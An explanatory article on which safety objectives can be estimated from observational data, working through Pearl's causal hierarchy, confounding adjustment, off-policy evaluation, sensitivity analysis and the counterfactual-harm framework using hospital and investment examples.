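# Factual and counterfactual safety objectives: what can be estimated from observational data

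## Data, causal models and what it means to estimate a quantity

A safety objective is a quantity that developers train a system to optimise or that an auditor tries to measure, such as an incident rate or the amount of harm the system causes. Many such quantities depend only on the situation, the action taken and the outcome. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) calls these objectives factual and contrasts them with counterfactual objectives, which also depend on what would have happened to the same person under a different action. The distinction matters for measurement because a system's records contain only what did happen.

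Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to advise doctors on whether to give patients a drug, and the doctors always follow the advice. The hospital has records of each past patient's condition at admission, whether they got the drug, and whether they recovered, which for this disease means they survived. These data are observational because nobody controlled or randomised who got the drug. The managers want to know how often the advice worked and how many patients it made worse off.

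If "worked" means that patients who got the drug survived, the hospital can count them from its records. If it means that the drug raised the survival rate, the hospital also needs to know what the rate would have been without the drug, and that depends on how the system chose which patients to treat. The number of patients made worse off is even harder to estimate, because the records don't show which of the patients who died on the drug would have lived without it.

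### One outcome per patient

X denotes the context (the patient's condition at admission), A the action (1 for the drug, 0 for no drug) and Y the outcome (1 for survival, 0 for death). Every patient has two potential outcomes: Y(1), whether they would survive with the drug, and Y(0), whether they would survive without it. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) stress in *Causal Inference* that these are two separate variables, not two draws of the same one. The file records the potential outcome for the action taken, so Y = Y(A).

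A patient who took the drug and died therefore has Y(1) = 0 and a blank for Y(0). The patient would have died anyway if Y(0) is 0, but the drug killed them if it is 1. Every row of the file has a blank like this, which statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference.

Writing Y = Y(A) assumes that "the drug" is a single treatment rather than several under one label, and that one patient's treatment does not change another patient's outcome. Vaccines are the standard example of the second assumption failing, because a person's chance of infection depends on who else in the community has been vaccinated.

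### A small causal model

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of equations that compute each variable from its causes and from unobserved noise, together with a probability distribution for the noise. The noise stands for everything about a patient that the recorded variables leave out. Given the noise values, the equations determine all the other variables, including the values they would have had under an action the patient never received.

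Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, work through a model that fits the hospital's case, except that physicians choose the treatment. It has three recorded variables: hypertension (X), the drug (A) and survival (Y). Behind them is a trait that nobody records, a natural resistance to the disease (R), which a quarter of patients have. Three further noise terms, U, V and W, equal 1 with probability 0.95, 0.9 and 0.7, and otherwise 0. Slightly rearranged, the equations are:

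- **Hypertension:** X = 1 if R = 1 and U = 1; otherwise X = 0. Only resistant patients show the symptom, and nearly all of them do.
- **Drug:** A = 1 if X = V; otherwise A = 0. Physicians give the drug to 90% of patients with hypertension and to 10% of the rest.
- **Survival:** if A = 1, then Y = R. If A = 0, then Y = 1 when R = W and Y = 0 when it does not. On the drug, resistant patients live and everyone else dies. Off the drug, resistant patients have a 70% chance of living and everyone else has a 30% chance.

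### Three kinds of question

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association (seeing), intervention (doing) and counterfactuals (imagining). The association level is also called "observational". We can use the drug model to answer questions at every level.

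An observational question is about the data as recorded. In the model, 2,900 of 10,000 patients take the drug and 2,150 of them survive, a survival rate of 74%, written P(Y = 1 | A = 1). Of the 7,100 who do not take it, 2,270 survive, or 32%, so the drug looks very effective.

An interventional question is about what would happen if someone set the action from outside. To answer it, we replace the equation for A with A = 1 for everybody and leave the other equations and the noise unchanged. Only the resistant quarter then survives, so P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1)) is 25%. Setting A = 0 for everybody gives 40%, so giving everybody the drug lowers survival by 15 percentage points compared with giving it to nobody.

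A counterfactual question is about what would have happened to a patient under the other action, given what did happen. An example is whether a patient who died without the drug would have survived with it. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Wu and Wang, 2026) describes the usual method for answering such questions, which has three steps called abduction, action and prediction.

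1. **Infer the noise from what was observed.** An untreated patient dies when R and W differ, so this one was either resistant with W = 0 or not resistant with W = 1. The model has 4,830 untreated deaths per 10,000 patients, of which 105 fit the resistant description and 4,725 the other. The chance that the patient was resistant is about 2%.
2. **Change the action.** Replace the equation for A with A = 1, and keep the updated beliefs about the noise.
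3. **Recompute the outcome.** On the drug a patient lives exactly when resistant, so this patient would have had about a 2% chance of living.

We can answer the managers' question about patients made worse off with the same steps. In the model, 750 of every 10,000 patients take the drug and die. All 750 are non-resistant, because resistant patients survive the drug. Without the drug, a non-resistant patient lives when W = 0, which has probability 0.3 and is independent of who got treated, so 225 of the 750 would have lived. Similarly, of the 2,150 patients who survived on the drug, 645 would have died without it. The physicians' choices therefore saved 645 people and killed 225, even though giving the drug to everyone would be a disaster.

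| Level | Question | Answer in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | What share of patients on the drug survived? | 74%, against 32% off it |
| Interventional | What share would survive if everyone got the drug? | 25%, against 40% if nobody did |
| Counterfactual | What share of those who died on the drug would have lived without it? | 30% |

All of this was easy because the equations were given. A real hospital has the file but not the equations. Wu and Wang note that the three-step method needs both a model of how the data arose and a way to recover the noise from the evidence, and either can be missing. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that data from one level are almost never enough to answer questions at a higher one, so the file alone can't replace the model.

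### Confounding, and two ways round it

In the records, survival is 42 points higher among patients who got the drug than among those who didn't, but a policy of giving the drug lowers survival by 15 points. The difference is due to resistance, which helps patients survive and, because it shows up as hypertension, also makes them more likely to get the drug. Most patients who got the drug therefore had good prospects already. A variable that affects both the action and the outcome in this way is called a confounder.

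A randomised trial removes the problem by replacing the equation for A with a coin toss. Both groups then contain the same mix of resistant and non-resistant patients, apart from chance differences, and their survival rates are close to 25% and 40%. But a trial still records only one outcome per patient. In Pearl's example, nobody can rerun the experiment on the people who took a drug to see how they would have done without it.

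Without a trial, the hospital may be able to estimate the same two numbers by comparing treated and untreated patients who have the same measured covariates (the recorded context, X). This requires an assumption called strong ignorability, which has two parts. First, among patients with the same X, the choice of action must be independent of the potential outcomes Y(0) and Y(1). Second, every action must have a positive probability at every value of X. The second part fails if, for example, physicians give the drug to every patient with hypertension, because there are then no untreated hypertensive patients to compare them with.

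The drug model satisfies both parts. Once hypertension is known, only V decides who gets the drug, and V has nothing to do with survival. So the hospital can work out the survival rate separately for patients with and without hypertension, then average the two rates using each group's share of the whole population:

P(Y(a) = 1) = Σₓ P(Y = 1 | A = a, X = x) · P(X = x)

Hypertensive patients are 23.75% of the population, and all of them survive on the drug. Of the remaining 76.25%, about 1.6% survive on it. The weighted average is 25%, which equals the interventional answer. The hospital got this figure from ordinary records, without measuring resistance. The same calculation for patients off the drug gives 40%.

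We can't confirm the assumption from the file. Doctors may also have gone by how ill a patient looked, which nobody recorded. Pearl points out that the assumptions of a similar graph, in which one measured variable affects both action and outcome, have no testable consequences, so the estimate depends on them entirely. Richens and colleagues assume there are no unobserved confounders when they derive their theorems, so the difficulty they find in measuring harm is not a confounding problem, and better adjustment would not fix it.

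### Not enough data, or the wrong kind

A quantity is identifiable if only one value of it is compatible with the distribution of the data and the stated assumptions. The distribution is what the hospital would see with an unlimited number of records. In Pearl's terms, the estimand is the formula that turns this distribution into an answer, such as the weighted average above. No such formula exists if the quantity is not identifiable. The estimate is the number obtained by applying the formula to a finite file. Sampling error affects only the estimate and shrinks as the file grows.

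Suppose the hospital had never recorded hypertension. With 10,000 patients it could estimate the 42-point gap in survival to within about 2 points either way, and with a million patients to within about 0.2. The true effect of the drug would still be minus 15 points. More rows would only make the estimate of the gap more precise, and the gap is a different quantity from the effect. Adding the hypertension column (and the assumption that goes with it) makes the effect identifiable, and more rows then make the estimate of the effect more precise.

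Some quantities cannot be estimated even from a perfect trial. In *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, De Lara (2025) imagines a randomised trial of a drug at doses from 0 to 10, with a health score as the outcome. The average score is about 7.8 at dose 4 and 9.7 at dose 6, with the same bell-shaped spread around each. Alice got dose 4 and scored 5, but the trial data don't determine what she would have scored at dose 6.

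De Lara gives two SCMs that both reproduce the trial data exactly. In one, patients keep their rank, so someone who does badly at dose 4 also does badly at dose 6, and Alice would have scored about 6.9. In the other, the ranks flip, and she would have scored about 12.6. Enrolling more patients would not help to choose between the SCMs, because the trial never observes the same person at both doses. *Retrospective Counterfactual Prediction by Conditioning on the Factual Outcome* (2026) generalizes this result for a choice between two treatments. Even under strong ignorability, two populations can produce identical data but have different expected counterfactual outcomes if they differ in the dependence between Y(0) and Y(1).

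An analyst can always get a single answer by adding an assumption, for instance that ranks never change. But *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) shows that any assumption strong enough to infer counterfactual probabilities from experimental results in general cannot be verified statistically. The analyst has to justify it from knowledge of the mechanism.

### Two senses of "counterfactual"

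The word "counterfactual" causes much confusion in this literature. *From What Ifs to Insights* (2025) finds no clear and comprehensive definition in use, and reports that researchers in causal inference typically mean an outcome that did not happen. In this broad sense, Y(0) is counterfactual for anyone who took the drug, and so is the average of Y(0) over a whole population. Quantities like that average are often identifiable, as the hypertension calculation showed.

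In the narrow sense, a counterfactual statement is a joint statement about one case under two actions, such as "this patient died on the drug and would have lived without it." Wang and colleagues borrow an example that separates the two senses. Someone offers you $10,000 for correctly calling a coin flip, and you say heads and lose. Calling heads rather than tails makes no difference on average, so the interventional effect is zero. But given that you said heads and lost, saying tails would have won you the $10,000. A model in Ibeling and Icard has the same structure, in that experiments show no effect even though the action decides the outcome in every case.

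From here on, "counterfactual" has the narrow sense. Wu and Wang give a workable test: a quantity is interventional if it can be calculated from the separate distributions of Y(0) and Y(1), and counterfactual if calculating it requires their joint distribution, meaning how often each pair of values occurs in the same person.

Other authors draw the line between interventional and counterfactual quantities differently, and they disagree on how to classify the effect of a treatment on the people who received it. In the drug model, 74% of the patients on the drug survive, and about 60% of them would have survived without it. The 60% figure concerns an action these patients did not receive, and *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) classifies such quantities as counterfactual. Wu and Wang call it interventional because it is an average of Y(0) within one group and does not require pairing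 each person's two outcomes. They add that the label doesn't affect whether the quantity can be estimated, and under strong ignorability it can.

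## Factual objectives and what they still assume

Richens and colleagues define a factual objective as the expected value of a function J(a, x, y), which assigns a number to each combination of action, context and outcome:

E[J | a, x] = Σ P(y | a, x) · J(a, x, y), summed over all outcomes y

If J is 1 when an incident happens and 0 otherwise, the objective is an incident rate. J can also be a patient's utility, a cost, or the reward a learning system collects over time. Once J is chosen, the only unknown is P(y | a, x), how often each outcome follows each action in each context. Richens and colleagues therefore write that an analyst can evaluate the objective "from data alone", meaning from samples of A, X and Y, without the causal model.

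This relies on their assumption that there are no unobserved confounders. P(y | a, x) describes the cases that received action a, but choosing an action requires P(y | x, do(a)). The two are equal when X contains all the confounders. When it doesn't, *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) warns that rewards estimated from P(y | a, x) can mislead a system learning which action to take. The gap between 74% and 25% survival in the drug model is an example.

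Some objectives penalise risk as well as rewarding a good average. One is the mean outcome minus a multiple of the variance, which Richens and colleagues count as factual although it doesn't quite fit their definition. The variance is E[Y²] − (E[Y])², and no fixed J has the square of an average as its expected value. But the mean and variance under an action depend only on the distribution of outcomes under that action, so an analyst can compare two actions without knowing how the same person would have fared under both. The same is true of medians and other percentiles. The rest of this section uses incident rates, but the same assumptions apply to these objectives.

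### What the logs give directly

A hospital can find its current incident rate by counting incidents. It needs no assumption about why staff acted as they did, because the rate already includes the effect of their choices. Koch and Imai (2026) make the broader point in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* that the expected loss of a decision rule is generally not identifiable unless that rule generated the data.

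Counting outcomes requires complete and accurate records of them. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways that records for language models fall short. Often only some of the outputs have labels, and the labels often come from an automated judge instead of the user. If the judge favours long answers, grading more answers makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

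The hospital may also want to know what the rate would be if staff acted differently, but the log doesn't record those outcomes. Statisticians call this problem off-policy evaluation, which means estimating the value of one policy (a rule for choosing actions) from data that a different policy produced. It requires either randomisation or strong ignorability. In software, randomisation usually takes the form of an A/B test, in which a company randomly assigns users to one of two versions of a product.

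### A tool that looks harmful in the logs

Suppose the hospital has an AI tool that checks prescriptions, and an incident is a medication error. Staff used the tool on 200 of 1,000 mild cases and 800 of 1,000 severe ones, because they thought severe cases needed it more.

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10 incidents in 200 (5%) | 80 in 800 (10%) |
| Severe | 240 in 800 (30%) | 80 in 200 (40%) |
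| All cases | 250 in 1,000 (25%) | 160 in 1,000 (16%) |

The incident rate is lower with the tool in both mild and severe cases, but higher overall, because the bottom row compares a group that is 80% severe with a group that is 20% severe. To remove this difference, we average each column using the severity mix of the whole population, which is half mild and half severe. That gives 17.5% with the tool and 25% without it. If severity is the only confounder, using the tool on everyone would cut the incident rate by 7.5 percentage points compared with using it on nobody, even though the raw rate is 9 points higher with the tool.

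The incident rate as deployed is 20.5% (410 of 2,000 cases), and it needs no adjustment. The 25% is also correct as the incident rate among cases that got the tool, but it is an error to read it as the tool's effect.

Suppose nobody recorded severity. The log then contains only the bottom row, which at least two different hospitals could have produced. One is the hospital above. In the other, all cases are alike and the tool itself raises the incident rate from 16% to 25%. Using the tool in every case would result in an incident rate of 17.5% in the first hospital and 25% in the second. No calculation on the log can distinguish the two hospitals, however long the log is.

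AI developers face the same problem. Frauen and colleagues give the example of a router, a program that decides which language model answers each query. If it sends harder queries to a larger model, that model looks worse in the logs than it is. They consider it an open question whether the prompt and logged context contain enough information to correct for this. A similar problem arises when users choose their own model. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, describe a reader who likes concise prose, chooses a model known for it and then rates its summaries highly. In their setting, outcomes are unconfounded only when the choice of model is randomised.

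### Three ways to adjust

The three standard methods for estimating what would happen under a changed action all assume strong ignorability. They differ in which part of the data the analyst has to model correctly.

**Adjustment with an outcome model** is the weighted average used above and in the drug model. The analyst estimates m(a, x), the average outcome among cases with action a and covariates x, then averages it over x, weighting each covariate group by its share of the population.

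When a policy varies the action, we use the rate for the action it would choose in each group. For example, using the tool only on severe cases would give 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20%.

An analyst can estimate m(a, x) by counting when there are two severity groups, but with hundreds of covariates they have to fit a regression or machine-learning model, and its errors carry over into the result. Researchers who work on recommendation systems and similar software call this approach the direct method. *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (2026) notes that it often has lower variance than weighting but is biased when the model is badly specified.

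**Inverse-probability weighting.** This method models how staff chose the action, and leaves the outcome alone.

1. Estimate the propensity e(a | x), the chance that a case with covariates x gets action a. For the tool it is 0.2 in mild cases and 0.8 in severe ones.
2. Give each case that got the tool a weight of 1 divided by its propensity, so 5 for mild cases and 1.25 for severe ones.
3. Add up the weighted incidents and divide by the whole population: (10 × 5 + 240 × 1.25) / 2,000 = 17.5%.

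With these weights, the 200 mild cases that got the tool stand in for all 1,000 mild cases, and the 800 severe ones for all 1,000 severe cases. Ben-Michael, Feller and colleagues (2021), in *The Balancing Act in Causal Inference*, explain that these are the only weights that give the treatment groups the same mix of covariates. To evaluate a new policy, the analyst weights each case by the probability that the new policy would take the logged action, divided by the probability that the old one took it. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) notes that this method is unbiased if the analyst knows the old policy. A company may know the old policy's probabilities exactly if its own software chose at random and recorded them, but a hospital has to estimate them.

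**Doubly robust estimation.** This starts with the outcome model and uses weighting to correct its mistakes:

V(a) = average over all n cases of [ m(a, X) + 1{A = a} · (Y − m(a, X)) / e(a | X) ]

Here 1{A = a} equals 1 for cases that got action a and 0 for the rest. Suppose the analyst's outcome model ignores severity and predicts a 25% incident rate for every case with the tool.

1. The prediction averages 25%.
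2. Among the 200 mild tool cases, the model predicts 50 incidents and there were 10. The error is −40, which becomes −200 with a weight of 5.
3. Among the 800 severe tool cases, it predicts 200 and there were 240. The error is +40, which becomes +50 with a weight of 1.25.
4. The total correction is −150 across 2,000 cases, or −7.5 points. The estimate is 17.5%.

The propensities have corrected the error from a bad outcome model, and a good outcome model can also make up for bad propensities. If the outcome model is right but the analyst wrongly sets every propensity to 0.5, the model's errors average zero within each severity group, so the wrong weights don't bias the estimate, which is again 17.5%. If both are wrong in these ways, the estimate is 25%. *Stable Probability Weighting* (2023) states the general property that the method tolerates a misspecified propensity model or a misspecified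 outcome model, but not both.

Despite its name, a doubly robust method does not protect against a missing confounder, which biases both the outcome model and the propensity model. If nobody recorded severity, the analyst can only predict 25% for every case with the tool and estimate a propensity of 0.5. All three methods then return 25%, the raw figure.

The correction can also add noise. Jin and Syrgkanis tested doubly robust estimates in a news-summarisation benchmark, using a small simulated experiment to make the correction. When the outcome model was fitted to confounded logs, the correction reduced the typical error in the models' estimated values from 0.048 to 0.039. When the outcome model was fitted to the experiment itself, and so was already less biased, the correction raised the error from 0.084 to 0.161.

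### When few cases got the action

The second part of strong ignorability, called overlap, requires every action to have a positive probability of being taken. In practice, that probability can be positive but still far too small for reliable estimation.

Suppose staff had used the tool on only 2 of the 1,000 mild cases, and on 800 severe cases as before. The propensity in mild cases is then 0.002, so each of the two cases gets a weight of 500. About nine times in ten, neither has an incident, and weighting gives an overall estimate of 15%. If one of them has an incident, the estimate jumps to 40%. The estimates would average 17.5% over many repetitions, so the method is still unbiased, but a hospital has only one log to estimate from.

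A low effective sample size is a common warning sign. The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, which is roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision. In the original example, the 1,000 tool cases have an effective sample size of 640. If only two of the tool cases are mild, leaving 802 in total, the effective sample size is about 8.

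An outcome model gives steadier estimates because it can use data from severe cases to predict mild ones, but the predictions then depend on what we assume the two groups share. In severe cases the tool cuts the incident rate from 40% to 30%. The rate for mild cases would fall from 10% to 7.5% if we assume the tool cuts the rate by a quarter everywhere, and to 0% if we assume it cuts it by 10 points everywhere. The true figure is 5%, and two mild cases with the tool are too few to tell which assumption is better. Doubly robust estimation doesn't solve this, since one incident among those two cases still moves its estimate by 25 points. If no mild case had got the tool, the overall rate with the tool would not even be identifiable without an assumption of this kind.

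Overlap gets worse when a policy makes many decisions in a row, because the weights multiply. If doctors agree with a proposed rule 80% of the time each hour, independently from hour to hour, only about 1% of patients get care that follows the rule for 20 hours.

Language models are an extreme case because, when the action is a whole written response, two models will rarely produce the same one. *The Replay Gap* (2026) notes that, with language-model agents, the model that produced the logs gives near-zero probability to most of the actions another model would take. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) measured the consequences by trying to rank five model configurations on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, using GPT-5's grades as the truth. Weighted estimates ordered pairs of configurations correctly 47% of the time, about the same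 as guessing.

Stabilising the weights was expected to fix this, and it raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the data to over 80%. But the rankings stayed near chance, because evenly spread weights don't help when the log contains few responses like those the new model would write. So a high effective sample size is not enough to trust an estimate, though a low one is still a reason to distrust it. Generating new responses and scoring them with a cheap automated judge, calibrated on a small set of the GPT-5 grades, ranked 94.4% of pairs correctly. Doubly robust estimation, which added the old logs, did no better at 94.1%.

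### How strong a hidden confounder must be

An analyst can use sensitivity analysis to ask how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to overturn the result. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) describes several families of methods, which measure the confounder's strength in different ways.

The marginal sensitivity model assumes that a case's true odds of getting the action differ from the odds estimated from its recorded covariates by at most a factor of Γ. As *Propensity Score Propagation* (2026) explains, Γ = 1 means no unmeasured confounding, and larger values allow more. At Γ = 2, the true odds can be anywhere between half and twice the estimated odds.

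In this example, the tool's log does not record severity. Half of all cases got the tool, so the estimated odds of getting it are 1 to 1 for every case. The raw result is that the tool raises the incident rate, and we want to know how large Γ must be before the tool might have no effect on that rate.

1. The 1,000 cases with the tool had a 25% incident rate. How the other 1,000 would have done with it is unknown, but a confounder of strength Γ can make their rate no lower than 25% / Γ. The lowest possible overall rate with the tool is the average of the two figures.
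2. The 1,000 cases without the tool had a 16% rate. For moderate values of Γ, the highest rate the others could have had without it is 16% × Γ, and again we take the average.
3. The two averages meet when Γ = 25/16, or about 1.56. Both are then 20.5%.

A hidden confounder that shifts the odds of getting the tool by a factor of 1.56 could therefore explain the whole gap. *Simultaneous Inference for False Discovery Proportions under Sensitivity Models for Observational Studies* (2025) calls this threshold the sensitivity value, Γ*, and a larger value means a more robust finding. In the example, severity shifts the odds by a factor of 4, since the odds are 4 to 1 in severe cases and 1 to 4 in mild ones. Even without the severity data, anyone who knew that staff strongly favoured severe cases would have had good reason to distrust the raw comparison.

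At Γ = 4, the same method puts the incident rate between 16% and 53% with the tool and between 10% and 40% without it. These ranges contain the true values, 17.5% and 25%, but they overlap so much that they don't show whether to use the tool. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends collecting data that resolves the confounding when the range is this wide. The analyst also has to choose Γ from outside knowledge, because the log contains no information about it.

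Medical studies often report an E-value instead. This is the factor by which a hidden confounder would have to raise both the chance of getting the action and the chance of the outcome to explain the result away. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it equals RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)). The tool's raw risk ratio is 25% / 16% = 1.56, which gives an E-value of 2.5. Severity is strong enough to explain the result away, because severe cases are four times as likely to get the tool and at least four times as likely to end in an incident.

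### Two treatment rules learned from hospital records

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) applies these methods to a real decision. Patients in septic shock, a dangerous drop in blood pressure caused by infection, usually get norepinephrine, but doctors disagree about when to add a second drug, vasopressin. The researchers used the records of 3,608 patients in California to learn a rule for deciding every hour whether to start vasopressin. They then evaluated the rule on 628 more patients from the same hospitals and 10,217 from 227 other hospitals.

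In the other hospitals, doctors started vasopressin in 31% of patients, and the rule would have started it in 87%. The rule's reward, estimated with a form of inverse-probability weighting, was 31 points higher than the doctors' (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). The reward combined survival with measures such as blood pressure. In a separate weighted regression, patients whose care matched the rule had lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 0.73 to 0.91).

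Overlap was limited. The rule recommended vasopressin for 2,362 patients who also received it at some point, but doctors started it in the recommended hour for only 338 of them (14%). In the 628 Californian patients, the confidence interval for the reward difference ran from −48 to 129.

The E-value was 1.46, so a hidden confounder that raised both the chance of care matching the rule and the chance of death by about 46% could explain the whole result. One that raised both by about 27% could make the result statistically insignificant, since the formula gives an E-value of about 1.27 for the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect. The records lacked the source of the infection and when doctors brought it under control. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, also list antibiotics and bacterial cultures as missing, and conclude that fairly small unobserved differences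 could have influenced the result.

Some of the other checks were reassuring. For example, matching the rule had no significant association with whether patients died in odd or even hours, an outcome it shouldn't affect. But the link with mortality lost statistical significance when the researchers used two-hour steps or gave all parts of the reward equal weight. Murray and colleagues also compare the result with randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, which together give a risk ratio for death of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04). Those trials didn't test this rule, and better timing might help more than the drug does on average. Still, a reduction in deaths as large as the one associated with the rule would be surprising. Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomised trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside.

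A large E-value is not always reassuring. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, evaluated a learned policy for prescribing clot-preventing drugs to 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea. The effective sample size was 0.21% of the data, which ruled out weighting, so Rhee relied on an outcome model. The model estimated a gain of 0.0101 over the doctors (p = 0.0002), or about 0.06 points on a disability scale from 0 to 6. The E-value was 18.4, although calculating it required a non-standard conversion.

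The reward depended mainly on disability three months later, and pre-treatment data predicted 70% of the variation in that disability. When Rhee subtracted the predicted outcomes from the reward, the gain fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.29). A patient's prognosis at admission is the same under either policy, so subtracting it should not change the true difference between them. Most likely, the outcome model had failed to separate the effects of severity and treatment, even though severity was in the records. Part of the fall may have occurred because the new reward also left out separate terms for death and near-full recovery, and because the subtraction could, by Rhee's estimate, remove up to 27% of a real benefit. The E-value did not reveal the problem because it only concerns confounders that are missing from the data.

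## How counterfactual harm is defined and computed

Researchers scored the vasopressin and stroke rules by average reward, in which a patient whom a rule saves offsets a patient whom it kills. Counterfactual harm separately counts the patient whom the rule kills. Computing it requires a definition of when an action has harmed someone, and Richens and colleagues take theirs from moral philosophy.

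### Worse off than otherwise

On the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms a person if they would have been better off without it, and benefits them if they would have been worse off. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg was an influential defender of this account. A doctor who slows an incurable disease benefits the patient, even though the patient's health keeps getting worse, because it would have worsened faster without the treatment.

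An operation that saves someone's life but leaves a scar harms them in one respect and benefits them overall. *What it means for an event to harm* states the account for harm in one respect. Richens and colleagues use the overall version, so the scar counts as harm only if the patient ends up worse off overall.

*A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (Klocksiem, 2012) answers five objections to the account, two of which affect how to measure harm. One is that the account seems to count every failure to help as a harm. If Alice keeps golf clubs she could have given to Bob, he is worse off than he would have been, but few people would say she harmed him. The other is pre-emption. If Alice steals Bob's clubs just before Eve would have stolen them, he is no worse off because of Alice, yet she does seem to have harmed him.

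### The formulas

To put a number on harm, an analyst needs a default action, written ā, and a utility function U(a, x, y), which measures how good outcome y is for the person after action a in context x. The analyst also needs an SCM to supply the counterfactual probabilities. Once someone has taken action a and outcome y has followed, the harm is:

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y\* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y)}, summed over all y\*

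Here y\* is an outcome the same person might have had under the default action. The first factor is the probability of that outcome given everything observed, including what actually happened. It comes from the three steps of abduction, action and prediction. The second factor is the utility the person lost, or zero if the default would have been no better. The benefit b(a, x, y) has the same formula with the two utilities swapped.

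Before anyone acts, the outcome is still unknown, so the expected harm averages h over the outcomes that action a might have:

E[h | a, x] = Σ P(y | a, x) · h(a, x, y), summed over all y

The max makes this a counterfactual objective because the analyst has to know which outcomes under ā go with which outcomes under a in the same person. Without the max, the formula would reduce to the average utility under ā minus the average under a, and the analyst could estimate the two averages separately.

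Richens and colleagues prove a simple relation between harm and benefit, their Theorem 1. For any two utilities u and u\*, max{0, u − u\*} − max{0, u\* − u} = u − u\*, because one of the two terms is always zero. Averaging over all cases gives:

E[b | a, x] − E[h | a, x] = E[U | a, x] − E[U | ā, x]

The right-hand side contains only expected utilities, which are factual. We can therefore estimate the difference between benefit and harm from data even when we can't estimate the size of either. It also follows that an agent maximising expected utility is indifferent between two actions if one exceeds the other in harm and benefit by the same amount.

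To make an agent care about the difference, Richens and colleagues subtract the harm again, with a weight λ that they call harm aversion. The result is the harm-penalised utility:

V(a, x, y) = U(a, x, y) − λ · h(a, x, y)

An agent that maximises the expected value of V accepts extra harm only if the extra benefit is at least 1 + λ times as large. When λ = 0, the agent maximises ordinary expected utility.

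### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Half of all patients with a certain disease die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, because half of the patients whom treatment 1 doesn't cure recover on their own.

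Richens and colleagues' SCM for this example has three independent, unobserved traits. Half of the patients are robust and survive without treatment, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. Patients survive treatment 1 if they are robust or not resistant, and survive treatment 2 if they are not allergic. The default action is no treatment, and utility is 1 for survival and 0 for death.

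| Out of 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would survive with or without it | 50 | 40 |
| Survive only because of it | 30 | 40 |
| Die only because of it | 0 | 10 |
| Would die with or without it | 20 | 10 |

The expected harm (third row) is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. The expected benefit (second row) is 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.4 for treatment 2. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, which equals the rise in survival from 50% to 80%, as Theorem 1 requires.

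Applying the formula for h to each patient gives the same answer. Someone who dies on treatment 2 must have been allergic. Allergy is independent of robustness in this model, so there is a 50% chance that they would have lived untreated. Their harm is 0.5, and since 20% of patients die this way, the expected harm is 0.1. Someone who dies on treatment 1 was not robust, so their harm is 0.

The 0.1 depends on the assumption that having the allergy is independent of whether a patient would have survived untreated. The harm from treatment 2 would be 0 if only non-robust patients had the allergy and 0.2 if only robust patients had it. Survival would be 80% every time, so a trial could not distinguish these cases.

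In the original model, an agent with any positive λ prefers treatment 1, because its expected harm-penalised utility is 0.8 and that of treatment 2 is 0.8 − 0.1λ. If a new version of treatment 2 cured 85% and killed 15%, its harm would be 0.075, and the agent would prefer it to treatment 1 for any λ below two thirds. With a higher λ, the agent would give up five percentage points of survival to avoid the deaths that treatment 2 causes.

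### Why a risk-averse assistant turns down a sure $10

Penalising variance is a more familiar way to make a system cautious than penalising harm, and it requires no counterfactuals. Richens and colleagues use an investment example to show that the two penalties can lead to very different choices.

Alice has invested $80, and her return is normally distributed with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any number K from 0 to 20, make a trade that adds exactly $10 to her return, or cancel the investment and give her $80 back. The default is to leave the investment alone (K = 1).

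An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies the investment by 20. A risk-averse assistant maximises the mean minus λ times the variance. Multiplying the investment by K scores 100K − 10,000λK², which is highest at K = 1/(200λ). The sure gain scores 110 − 10,000λ, and cancelling scores 80.

| λ | Multiply by the best K | Add $10 | Cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 125 (K = 2.5) | 90 | 80 |
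| 0.003 | 83 (K = 1.67) | 80 | 80 |
| 0.004 | 62.5 (K = 1.25) | 70 | 80 |

The assistant prefers to raise the stakes when λ is below about 0.0031 and to cancel when λ is above that, so the sure gain is not its first choice at any value of λ. The trade leaves Alice with the market risk she already had, and the variance penalty applies to all of that risk, although the assistant did not create it.

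If the only alternative were to leave the investment alone, the risk-averse assistant would take the $10, since the variance is the same either way. It turns the money down because changing how much Alice has at stake scores higher. At λ = 0.004, her own investment scores only 60, so by the assistant's standard she should not have made it.

A harm-averse assistant maximises the expected return minus λ times the expected harm. Adding $10 never leaves Alice worse off than the default, so it scores 110 whatever λ is. Cancelling has an expected harm of about $51, because Alice would often have earned more than $80, so this assistant never cancels.

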